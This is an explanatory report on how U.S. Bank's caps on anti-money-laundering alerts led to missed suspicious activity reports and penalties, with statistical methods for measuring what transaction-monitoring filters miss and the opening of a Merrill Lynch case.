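A consultant later examined three queries to see how many alerts the rule had suppressed in 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice reported up to 6,000 "productive" alerts, while FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) put the number at about 6,888. Security Blanket's cap of 500 a month allowed 6,000 alerts a year, so the rule may have suppressed about as many alerts from three queries as that cap allowed in total.

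### Why a cap differs from a threshold

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, 1% of them are risky, and its software ranks accounts perfectly by risk. With a cap of 500 alerts, investigators see 500 of the 1,000 risky accounts, or half. The bank then buys another bank of the same size. If 1% of the combined 200,000 accounts are risky, there are now 2,000 risky accounts, and investigators see a quarter of them under the same cap.

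With a threshold, alerts would have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, and someone would have had to hire investigators or argue for a higher threshold. Under the cap, investigators get 500 alerts both before and after the purchase, and every one is worth reading. The lowest score on the list is higher after the purchase, but nobody has much reason to check it.

U.S. Bank lowered its cap as it grew. At the invented bank, the 2004 cap of 1,500 would have covered all 1,000 risky accounts. If that bank had then doubled in size, the 2009 cap would have covered a quarter of its risky accounts.

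A bank with 30 investigators can review only so many alerts in a month, so there is a reasonable case for starting with the highest scores and stopping at some point. The bank can still count the alerts that nobody reached. U.S. Bank's wire queries left such a count, so the authorities could later compare 57,000 flagged customers with fewer than 100 reviews. Security Blanket's cap kept the excess from becoming alerts, so there was no backlog from which a manager could see that the bank needed more staff.

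FinCEN had already penalized another bank over the same practice. Its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) against Wachovia found, among other things, that the bank had capped alerts to suit the number of compliance staff available. Wachovia handled more than six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks, yet its staff routinely adjusted the system to raise about 300 alerts a month on those customers. When Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of wire alerts began to fluctuate and at times passed 500. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied the findings. Criminal activity is unlikely to stay constant, so an alert count that hardly changes from month to month is a warning sign, and an examiner can spot it without reading individual transactions.

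The number of alerts from U.S. Bank's Security Blanket hardly changed after the bank officially ended the cap on them. A new anti-money-laundering officer joined in July 2012 and soon ordered the cap removed. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, which staff had chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The thresholds might in time have let alerts rise with the bank's business, but the bank had based them on the old cap without asking which scores were suspicious. It kept the caps on queries until 2014. FinCEN did not distinguish between the two arrangements and treated the bank as having fixed its alert numbers until July 2014.

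### What the bank's own tests found

For its below-threshold tests, the bank sampled query alerts that fell just outside the caps, had investigators review them, and calculated how many led to a SAR.

In December 2009 the officer then in charge of the anti-money-laundering program reported the results in a memo to the chief compliance officer. Staff had tested 47 items that fell less than 10% outside the limit, and 17 of them had led to a SAR. The officer gave the rate as 26%, and prosecutors later repeated that figure, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts they reviewed, or 4%. Forty-seven items is a small sample, and the survey covered alerts of every kind. Still, the discarded items that U.S. Bank tested led to SARs several times as often as the alerts other banks reviewed, so its limits were almost certainly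 too strict.

Later results were worse. In November 2011 the employee who managed SearchSpace told the same officer that SAR rates on the four queries tested had averaged between 30% and 80% over the previous year. At the top of that range, four out of five extra alerts would have led to a report. The U.S. Department of Justice used the range in its complaint, while FinCEN gave an average of 50%. Both figures could be right if each query had its own average and FinCEN combined them.

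The tests covered only a few queries and only the items closest to the limit, so the bank could not use them to estimate how much it was missing in total. The tests were meant to show whether the limits should move, which did not require that estimate. Members of the committee that set the limits agreed that they should move, but the committee did not change them because the bank did not have enough investigators to handle more alerts.

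In April 2012, a year after the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, the bank ended the tests. The SearchSpace manager, who also kept the committee's minutes, gave as a reason in them that a "majority" of the customers the tests had caught would eventually cross the limit anyway, and investigators would review them then. The colleague who came up with this argument had told him that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the limit. In the same message, which ended with "just sayin," the colleague thought the bank could argue that at least some would.

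The argument would have been weak even if the numbers had supported it, because a customer who crosses the limit later has usually done something more suspicious by then, and the bank has reported nothing in the meantime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the main reason was the high SAR rates, which the bank was not addressing because it lacked the resources. The manager left this out of the minutes partly because he knew that the OCC could ask to see them and would disapprove.

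Prosecutors later used the tests to argue that the bank had willfully failed to file reports, citing them as one way its officials knew what they were missing. The bank could have been liable even without the tests, because willfulness under the Bank Secrecy Act's civil provisions includes recklessness, and FinCEN wrote that it had previously told the industry it considered capping alerts based on staffing reckless.

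### About thirty investigators

For much of the period U.S. Bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. In 2012, when it held over $340 billion in assets, it had 32 according to the Justice Department and 30 according to FinCEN. Competitors paid investigators more and hired them away. The chief compliance officer, who took the post in 2007, and the officer he chose to run the anti-money-laundering program were both lawyers with no experience in that work.

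According to the U.S. Department of Justice's account of the facts, staff first acknowledged the connection between caps and headcount in writing in 2005. In a complaint filed the same day as that account, the department said an employee made much the same remark "no later than 2007" and called it "a risk item."

The December 2009 memo was mainly a request for more people. Its author projected that the bank would file 47% more SARs that year than in 2007, receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, and handle 160% more recommendations to close accounts. Staff had grown by 15.6% but were "stretched dangerously thin." He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the test results called for more alerts, and asked for a meeting. When he got no answer, he sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

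The shortage affected other sources of information too. In July 2010 employees proposed a database to track subpoenas and other legal demands, so that someone would review the accounts of the customers they concerned. The employees expected the database to produce 340 alerts a month. The officer who had been asking for staff replied that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them." The bank did not adopt the proposal at that time, or a narrower version limited to grand jury subpoenas.

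Some transactions never reached SearchSpace. From May 2009, people without an account at the bank could send money through Western Union at its branches. The bank knew that its software would not monitor these people, and it considered the service one of its riskiest products. In 2012 its branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Branch employees filled in forms about transfers that looked like money laundering, but nobody in the anti-money-laundering department investigated the forms until June 2013. When the new anti-money-laundering officer raised the problem in an email in December 2012, the chief compliance officer rebuked him for putting it in writing.

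More alerts would not have solved everything. Scott Tucker ran an illegal payday lending business and was one of the bank's two largest customers in Kansas City. SearchSpace flagged an account belonging to his brother, and in 2011 an analyst asked the branch to explain a series of withdrawals. A branch employee hesitated to contact such a valuable customer, and as the 30-day filing deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report. The bank filed no report on Tucker until prosecutors sent it a subpoena in November 2013. By then, most of the more than $2 billion in revenue that his lending companies took in between 2008 and 2012 had passed through the bank.

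### The manager who validated his own system

An independent validation should have brought the caps to senior managers' attention. The OCC found in 2008 that the bank had not validated SearchSpace properly. The bank then produced a validation, but in 2010 the OCC found that the validator was not independent, because his main responsibilities involved SearchSpace, and recommended an independent validation.

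According to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, the SearchSpace manager wrote a "biannual SearchSpace Model validation" himself and asked a colleague to sign it. He assured the colleague that by signing he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything." The colleague read the document and signed to say that it made sense and he believed it was accurate. This practice continued into 2013.

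The manager knew that it would not satisfy a regulator. He told the colleague that the OCC could force the bank to hire outside auditors and probably would at some point, but that this would cost "tens of thousands . . . minimum." Until then, he wrote, "you are sufficient." The bank gave the OCC a different explanation, that it planned to replace SearchSpace soon, but it did not do so until 2014.

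The colleague did not meet the standards of effective challenge, because he was not independent of the person he was checking and had no apparent power to change anything. The manager was just as unsuitable, because he ran the system, carried out the below-threshold tests, wrote the minutes of the meetings that discussed them, and validated the result. He did not set the bank's staffing, and some of his test reports were frank. But anyone who wanted to know how well the filter worked was relying on one employee, who had a motive to protect his supervisor.

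### What the regulator knew

The OCC's examiner for the program had repeatedly warned bank officials not to fit their monitoring to the size of their staff. Members of the committee that set the limits discussed the OCC's disapproval of numerical caps and the possibility that it might take action over them.

During its 2008 and 2010 reviews, the OCC had also received documents from the bank listing monthly targets for Security Blanket alerts, the number of query alerts that staff were working on, and the results of below-threshold tests. The bank did not disclose that it had based the limits on its resources, even when examiners asked how it managed alerts. An examiner who compared the targets with the test results might have worked this out. The bank's concealment explains much of the delay, but supervisors had some of the evidence for years.

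People inside the bank gave different accounts of what the OCC had been told. When new compliance officers arrived in 2012, the former chief compliance officer, by then in a higher post, discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps. He told them the OCC knew all about the bank's monitoring practices and so had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 the previous anti-money-laundering officer told a fellow manager that the program relied on "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the OCC.

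That same year the new officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive, warning that the alert caps could lead to missed SARs, fines and a large review of old transactions, all of which later happened. But before it went to the chief executive, the former chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added good news about the program.

In February 2014 a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found signs that it was restricting alerts and began to ask questions. Bank staff avoided answering fully for several months. The new anti-money-laundering officer then told the bank's new chief risk officer that the OCC had not known about the practice after all. In June, ten years after the first cap was set, the chief risk officer had the bank hire outside lawyers to investigate.

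### Counting the missed cases

After senior managers learned of the caps in 2014, they hired a consultant to work out what the bank had missed. The consultant reviewed 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the limits, and labeled 26 of them (38%) "productive or potentially productive," meaning there was no reasonable explanation for the activity. In a second sample, drawn from accounts that Security Blanket had scored but that fell below its limit, 21 of 97 (about 22%) received the same label. Some of these accounts might not have led to a SAR after a full investigation, so the rates are not directly comparable with the bank's own.

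The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept Security Blanket's cap at 1,000 rather than cutting it to 500. The higher cap would have added at most 16,500 alerts over those 33 months, so at least about one in 30 would have led to a SAR. This partly supports the bank's view that queries were a better use of investigators' time. It also means that the alerts the bank gave up were about as likely to lead to a SAR as the average alert that large banks review.

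OCC's *Consent Order* (2015), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, required it to re-examine past transactions, have enough staff to clear alerts, and use "statistically valid processes" to check thresholds. This review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, on transactions worth $719,465,772. About one alert in 11 led to a SAR.

The Justice Department and FinCEN agreed on these totals but broke them down differently.

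| What the bank re-examined | Late SARs, Justice Department | Late SARs, FinCEN | Value, FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity lost to caps and narrow queries, July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | Not listed | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers, January to June 2014 | 431 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers (FinCEN adds cash vault services) | 136 | 162 | Over $380 million |

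The Justice Department's three groups add up to 1,554, while FinCEN's four account for all 2,121. The department also gave a much lower value for high-risk customers, just over $120 million. FinCEN attributed 1,528 late SARs, worth over $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. Those 1,528 include the 541 from 2015 and 2016, after the bank had lifted its caps, so 987 is a safer count of the late SARs caused by the caps.

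Even the 987 reports are only part of the total, because the bank reviewed six months of each faulty practice and the caps had lasted at least five years. If every half-year was about as bad, the bank failed to file roughly 10,000 reports. This estimate is rough because the bank was smaller in the earlier years and the rate may have varied. Nobody carried out the longer review needed for an actual count.

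### The penalties

On February 15, 2018, prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felony violations of the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to drop the charges after two years if the company complied with the settlement. The U.S. attorney in Manhattan accused the bank of running its anti-money-laundering program "on the cheap," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

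The company owed $528 million under its agreement with prosecutors, including a $453 million forfeiture and the OCC's $75 million penalty. FinCEN assessed an overlapping penalty of $185 million, but required only $70 million beyond the $528 million. The Federal Reserve (2018) fined the parent company $15 million and ordered it to make sure that examiners got complete answers. U.S. Bancorp (2018) gave the total as $613 million in a statement expressing regret. That total was not for the caps alone, because the settlement also covered the Tucker accounts, the Western Union transfers and over 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions.

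By then, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and replaced SearchSpace. It employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012. The OCC ended its order in December 2018, and the Federal Reserve (2019) ended its own order a year later.

In March 2020 FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*, a note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that this was the first time FinCEN had penalized a bank compliance officer for his part in a program's failures. In announcing the penalty, FinCEN cited the OCC's warnings and the earlier public cases against other banks. Two of LaFontaine's subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and he had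 received the memos about staff who were "stretched dangerously thin."

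## How to measure what a filter misses

To estimate how many cases its filter misses in total, a bank has to draw random samples from everything the filter did not pass on, including the items with the lowest scores. U.S. Bank's tests could not provide that estimate.

Reviewing more alerts does not show how many cases the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that findings on reviewed items cannot put any useful limit on that number. Suppose two banks have the same alerts and findings, but every unreviewed transaction is harmless at one bank and criminal at the other. A calculation based only on reviewed items produces the same result for both banks, so it can't rule out the worst case for either.

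### Sampling what nobody reviewed

The bank first lists everything nobody reviewed in a fixed period, such as a month. The list should come from its payment records so it includes transactions that never reached the monitoring software. Each item also has to contain enough information for someone to judge it. A reviewer who sees only one $9,400 deposit by a restaurant owner can't tell that the owner made three more, so the bank might treat each customer's activity over the month as one item.

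Staff then sort the items into bands by score, with a separate band for items that have no score, and draw a random sample from each. They can sample some bands more heavily than others, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The bank should fix the sample sizes before anyone reads the results, because the usual error calculations don't hold if staff can keep sampling until they like the answer.

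Reviewers should judge the sampled items without knowing their scores. An investigator who knows that the software rated a customer as harmless may close the file quickly and miss the kind of case the test is meant to find. One way to hide the scores is to mix the sampled items into the ordinary queue of alerts.

Finally, the bank weights each bad item found by one divided by its chance of selection. If staff reviewed one item in 50 from a band, each bad item they found there counts as 50. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, used this method after oversampling the reports with the least certain model predictions. It gives the weighted and unweighted rates side by side.

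### A worked example

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 items in a month and passes 10,000 to investigators, who review them all and find 500 that deserve a report. The bank then samples the other 990,000 in two bands.

| Band | Items | Reviewed | Bad items found | Each find stands for | Bad items in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on by the filter | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
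| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 400 | 8 | 50 | About 400 |
| All lower scores | 970,000 | 3,000 | 0 | About 323 | 0 to about 970 |

The weights greatly change the estimate. Without them, 8 finds in 3,400 reviews would give an estimate of about 2,300 missed cases among the 990,000 unreviewed items, because the sample heavily overrepresents items just below the threshold.

The 970 in the last row comes from the rule of three. If a share p of the items in a band is bad, the chance that n random items include no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the bank reviews 3,000 random items and finds none bad, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the band is bad. That limit still allows for about 970 bad items among the band's 970,000, almost twice as many as the filter caught.

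The filter caught 500 of 900 bad items, a recall of about 56%, if the bottom band contains none, and 500 of 1,870, or about 27%, if it contains 970. The true range is wider because the figure of 400 bad items in the middle band is estimated from only eight finds. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine bands by dividing the 5% allowance for error between them. With an even split, the upper limits are about 780 bad items in the middle band and 1,190 in the bottom one, so the bank can claim a recall of at least 20%.

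A bank that tested only the middle band would report a recall of 56%, when the true figure might be half that. Testing just below the threshold shows whether it is in the right place for the kinds of activity the filter can recognize. Missed cases with very low scores often involve activity the filter doesn't recognize. A filter tuned on cash deposits at branches, for example, may give almost no score to someone laundering money through the bank's payment app. Neither lowering the threshold by a tenth nor sampling the items just below it would catch that customer.

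### The cost of certainty

To narrow the range enough to show that the bottom band contains fewer than 100 bad items, the bank would have to review about 29,000 items and find none bad. That is nearly three times as many as its investigators review in a month. A cleverer procedure would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that for an audit to be valid wherever the missed cases are, the number of reviews must be roughly proportional to the size of the pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. With error rates of 5%, that means at least 8,700 reviews on average in this example.

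Finding just one relevant item can also raise the upper limit on missed items considerably. In their example, an auditor reviews 300 of 70,000 excluded items. The upper limit is 853 if none of the 300 is relevant, 1,287 if one is, and 1,668 if two are.

Banks can make better use of their reviewers' time by dividing cases into bands and sampling from each, rather than sampling at random from everything. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), the Reserve Bank of Australia compared simple random sampling with taking 60 items from each of ten bands. Over 1,000 simulated trials, sampling by band reduced the variance of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

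The score can also help set each item's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance depends on its views and a risk score, with a small constant added so that even the lowest-scoring items can enter the sample. Items without a score get a typical one. The resulting samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone, and weights correct the estimate for this oversampling.

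Sampling can favor high-scoring items too heavily. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that selecting items in proportion to their score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. When they used the fourth power of the score instead, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as in the proportional version. Low-scoring items then rarely enter the sample, so any bad one that does gets a very large weight. A bank worried about what its model can't detect therefore has reason to keep a substantial sample of the lowest-scoring items.

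A pilot sample carries a similar risk. *Falcon* (2026), a system for filtering documents, audits its results with a sample separate from the one used to build its model. It divides the scores into narrow bins, reviews 1% of each, and measures how mixed the results are. When bad items are rare, most bins' pilot samples will contain none, so those bins will look perfectly uniform. A bank that assigned its remaining reviews on this measure alone would stop reviewing those bins, even though it knew least about them.

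### Running a challenger model

A challenger model is a second model that a bank runs on the same data as the one in use. People then review the items that only one model flagged. Reviewing these items is enough to decide which model is better, as the earlier comparison of Models A and B showed.

Reviewers need to examine disagreements between the old and new models in both directions, because a new model can lose cases as well as gain them. *STRAL* (2026) reports tests of methods for updating a filter that screens security alerts. In one test, the updated filter caught 3,000 events the original had missed and missed 2,328 the original had caught. A manager who saw only the net gain of 672 would not know that the update had also introduced new misses. In another test, a more cautious procedure gained 1,935 detections without losing any, but it required 25,550 labels, compared with 2,000 for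 the standard method.

Items that neither model flags remain invisible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. The research comes from Capital One, a US bank, and Columbia University, and concerns language models that judge whether factual claims are true. But the formula also works for missed cases, since a model that misses one has in effect accepted a false claim that the transaction is harmless. If the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad items, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both miss

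p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model misses 10% of cases and another misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 0.5% of cases, so the weaker model catches nine-tenths of what the better one misses. In the worst case, the weaker model misses everything the better one misses. Both then miss the same 5%, and reviewing the cases where the models disagree reveals none of the better model's errors.

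Buying the challenger from a different vendor may not help much. In Gorbett and colleagues' test of 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal states. Each model's accuracy mattered more than which family it came from.

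*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger group of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. If that also holds for transaction monitoring, then when a bank upgrades both models, they may disagree less, and their disagreements may reveal a smaller share of the remaining misses.

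A bank that uses language models can check for some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims in the same pair, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum for shared errors, sometimes a very low one, because models can also be wrong consistently, and this check misses those errors.

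### Estimating what both models missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two models to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists use it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one model finds 400 true cases, the other finds 300, and 200 appear on both lists. The first model found two-thirds of the second model's cases. If it also finds two-thirds of all cases, the total is 600 (400 × 300 ÷ 200). Together the models found 500 different cases, so about 100 are on neither list.

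Using the overlap between two models to estimate how many cases both missed works only if the second model is no more likely to find a case the first one found than any other case. Two models trained on the same past alerts will tend to catch the same obvious cases and miss the same unusual ones. This increases the overlap and makes each model look more thorough than it is. If both models found the same 400 cases and nothing else, the estimate would be 400 cases in total and none missed, even if both had missed thousands.

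The table uses the formula for shared errors to show how much this matters. The counts stay at 400, 300 and 200, and only the correlation between the models' errors changes. The two positive values are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for language models from different families and from the same family. The correlation between the errors of a bank's models might be higher or lower.

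| Correlation between errors | Total cases | Escaped both models | Recall of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.26 | About 800 | About 300 | 50% |
| 0.36 | About 1,000 | About 500 | 40% |

The bank can't tell from its counts which row it is in. The standard 95% interval, about 566 to 633 for these counts, doesn't help because it accounts for chance variation but assumes independence. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used two text classifiers that flagged 49 and 56 items, 30 of them in common, for an estimated total of about 91. Because the classifiers were probably not independent, the paper sensibly treats this estimate as a diagnostic and not as a count.

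Even mild dependence between lists can cause a large error. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) includes a simulation with three lists, in which the second list was slightly more likely to include people already on the first (60% against 50%). 12.5% of the population was on none of the lists, but the method estimated under 5%. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), such dependence is common in health records, where a patient on one list is often more likely to appear on another.

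Errors in the labels can instead make the estimate too high. In a simulation with 500 true cases of a disease, *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) found that the standard method estimated about 697 cases on average when some recorded diagnoses were wrong. False cases on one list seldom match any on the other, so the overlap looks too small. Estimates from random samples of 100 people averaged 496 but varied widely.

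A random sample makes the better second list because it is drawn by chance and so can't share a model's blind spots. But 10% of the people in that simulation had the disease, and bad transactions are much rarer, so a bank would need a far larger sample. Capture-recapture takes little extra work once both models have run and people have reviewed what they flagged, and it can still be useful as a warning. If the estimated number of cases that both models missed is high, and the labels are sound, the true number is probably even higher.

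### Planted cases

A bank can also create transactions that should raise an alert and check whether they do. If staff enter them where real payments enter, the test covers every step from the data feed to the alert queue and can catch failures that no sample of scores would reveal.

Staff can design such tests by varying a known case. The restaurant owner's four deposits of $9,400 would trigger a rule that looks for repeated deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. Staff could change the deposits to $6,900, spread them over five weeks, or divide them between two branches. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari distinguish two ways to score these tests. Suppose staff create five variants of each of 100 cases, and the filter misses 40 of the 500 variants. The average miss rate is 8%, but if those 40 came from 30 different cases, 30% of the cases have at least one variant that gets through. The 30% figure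 is more relevant when a launderer can keep changing tactics.

Results from testing a filter on variants of known cases apply only to the variations someone thought to include. Using those results to estimate the miss rate for all bad items would also require the original cases to be a random sample of those items, but a bank's known cases mostly come from its old filter. The test can show that a filter is fragile, but a filter that passes may still miss other kinds of money laundering.

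Developers can test a filter on synthetic data, where every criminal transfer is known. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reduces one such dataset by keeping every criminal transfer but only a weighted sample of the harmless ones. A developer can then measure recall on all the criminal transfers without running an expensive language model on the whole dataset. This gives the exact recall for the simulated criminals, though recall for real ones may differ.

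### Cases that came from outside

Back-testing against outside cases starts with customers the bank learned about from a source other than the filter, such as a police inquiry, a subpoena, a news report or a referral from a branch employee. Staff confirm that each customer's activity deserved a report, then check whether the filter had flagged it before the outside information arrived.

Suppose police inquiries lead a bank to 60 such customers, and the filter had already flagged 24 of them. That suggests a recall of 40%. But police sometimes ask about a customer because the bank has filed a SAR. If 15 of the 60 came to light because the filter's flags had led to SARs, excluding them leaves 9 flagged out of 45, or 20%.

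Outside cases also reflect what the police investigate. A filter could do well on drug cases, which produce many subpoenas, and miss a type of fraud that nobody is pursuing. The test is still worth running, because it uses real customers, some of whom will have scored far below the threshold.

Employee referrals can serve the same purpose. A consultant examined a sample of the forms that U.S. Bank's branch employees filled in about Western Union transfers between June 2009 and December 2011. The consultant concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 suspicious activity reports because it left such forms unread, according to *United States Department of the Treasury v. U.S. Bank National Association* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2018).

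### A SAR is a judgment

All these tests except planted cases and synthetic data depend on someone deciding which items are bad, and banks usually count an item as bad if it leads to a SAR. A SAR records a judgment rather than a proven crime, and an investigator can be right to file one on an innocent customer. A below-threshold test therefore measures how many SARs the bank failed to file because of the filter, which is what matters for compliance, but not how many criminals went undetected.

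Reviewers also differ in what they count as a missed case. If one bank's investigators report anything odd and another's report only strong cases, the first bank will find more "missed cases" below the same threshold. The cases counted may not be SARs, as when U.S. Bank's consultant called 26 of 68 accounts "productive or potentially productive."

Reviewers who overlook bad items make the filter look better than it is. The bank can measure how often they do this by planting known cases in the sample. If reviewers recognize at least 80% of bad items, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari would divide the upper limit by 0.8, which raises the 970 in the worked example to about 1,210. Planted cases may be easier to recognize than real ones, so even the adjusted limit could be too low.

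False finds distort the estimate more when bad items are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark one harmless item in 1,000 as bad. They would make about three such errors among the 3,000 items sampled from the bottom band. Each find stands for 323 items, so the bank would estimate about 970 missed cases that didn't exist.

If the bank knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct for them. The standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues use, subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate and divides the result by the difference between the reviewers' recall and their false-positive rate. In the middle band, reviewers marked 2% of the sample as bad. If they catch 90% of bad items and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones, the true rate is about 1.1%, and the band contains about 225 missed cases instead of 400. A second person should check every item marked bad before the bank multiplies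 the count by 50 or 323.

Language models could make larger samples affordable. Pinterest uses one to label its daily samples at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and has people check a random part of each sample. A bank that tried this would need the same human check, because a labeling model that makes the same mistakes as the filter would label the missed cases harmless. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one language model to grade others. The grader overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.

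### When to test, and when to change the filter

Supervisors have set few firm intervals for testing, and the Federal Reserve dropped the annual review from its guidance in 2026. *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), calls for tests before and after a system goes live and for ongoing analysis. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes a review of the whole system, usually annual, and treats below-threshold tests as a regular need because fixed rules don't adapt by themselves. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), a trade site's advice to compliance staff, says examiners may also run their own tests above and below the threshold.

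A reasonable minimum is one full test a year, with the sampling spread over the months. Reviewing 250 items a month from the bottom band gives 3,000 a year, which is enough for the limit in the worked example, and a new problem might show up within weeks. The bank should also test before it raises a threshold or retires a rule, and after a merger, a new product or a change to the model or its data. Planted cases take little effort to reuse, so staff could run them every month and after every software update.

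Pinterest measures far more often because software does most of the labeling. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy and alerts the responsible employee if the weekly average moves by more than a set amount, typically 5% to 6.5%. Staff then repeat the labeling and have experts check the items that most influence the result before accepting that the change is real.

A bank also needs to decide in advance what result will make it act. The 2026 guidance suggests that banks consider adjusting or rebuilding a model when its performance "deviates meaningfully from expectations," but it leaves them to set those expectations. U.S. Bank had test results for years but no rule that required it to make a decision based on them.

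The natural comparison for the band just below the threshold is the lowest-scoring alerts that investigators already review. If 2% of those alerts lead to a report, and 2% of the items sampled from the band would too, the bank is reviewing one group and ignoring another that is equally suspicious. It should lower the threshold or explain in writing why it won't. In the worked example, reviewing the whole middle band would triple the investigators' workload and find about 400 more cases, or one for every 50 reviews. A bank might reasonably decide to review only the upper part of the band, but staff shortages alone would be a poor reason to ignore the result.

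When reviewers confirm a missed case in the bottom band, staff should work out why it scored so low, search for others like it, and write a new rule or retrain the model instead of lowering the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch the case might leave the bank with hundreds of thousands of items to review. If a planted case never reaches the software, that one failure justifies stopping to repair the data feed. If the sample contains no missed cases but the upper limit is still too high, the bank needs more reviews before it can say whether the filter needs changing.

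After any change to the filter, the bank has to draw a new sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that a bank can't use the same findings both to redesign a filter and to certify the new version. If a bank writes a rule to catch the eight cases it found in the middle band, the rule will probably catch all eight, but the bank will learn almost nothing from that about the other 392.

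## Bank of America and Merrill Lynch: a score cutoff kept after tests showed misses

Bank of America regularly tested its filter by sampling alerts that had scored too low for an investigation and estimating how many would have led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). It kept finding missed cases, and by April 2020 the estimates were high for some groups of alerts. The bank did not lower the threshold until December 2023, more than three and a half years later.

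These dates come from the June 29, 2026, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm. The SEC regulates brokers, which have their own duty to file SARs. Merrill relied on its parent's monitoring program to help meet that duty but remained legally responsible for it. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings.

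### How Event Processor selected cases

Event Processor was software that gathered alerts, which the bank called events, from automated monitoring systems and from employees who had referred something suspicious. It merged events into event groups and gave each group a risk score. A group that scored 20 or more became a case for investigators to examine. Nobody investigated lower-scoring groups for a possible SAR.

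Merging alerts makes sense because it lets an investigator see a customer's events together, and several weak signs can add up to a strong one. A group's score could also rise later if the bank detected related events.

Suppose the restaurant owner's cash deposits are worth 8 points, and a teller who finds her answers evasive refers her, which adds another 8. (These points are invented, since the SEC did not explain how the software calculated its scores.) Her total of 16 is below the cutoff of 20, so no investigator looks at her account, even though an employee asked for a review. Employee referrals are supposed to catch what the software misses, but at Bank of America they went through the same scoring as everything else. Some referrals may have carried enough points to reach 20 on their own.

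Low-scoring events also expired. If a group had not become a case after 13 months, the software "retired" its 13-month-old events without an investigation and put any newer ones into a new group. A customer who spaced out her activity could therefore stay hidden from investigators indefinitely. If the restaurant owner sets off one 8-point event every seven months, the software retires the first before the third arrives, so she never has more than 16 points, however many years she continues.

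Event Processor was therefore a triage layer for activity that other systems or employees had already flagged, so the bank had a list of everything Event Processor left out and only needed to investigate a sample.

### What the samples showed

The bank defined "SAR Yield" as the likelihood that an event group would require a SAR if someone investigated it. Both Bank of America and Merrill regularly reviewed estimates of this yield for groups scoring below 20. The SEC found that from April 2020 to September 2024 the estimates were high for certain groups, and in some instances higher than the yields for groups scoring 20 or above.

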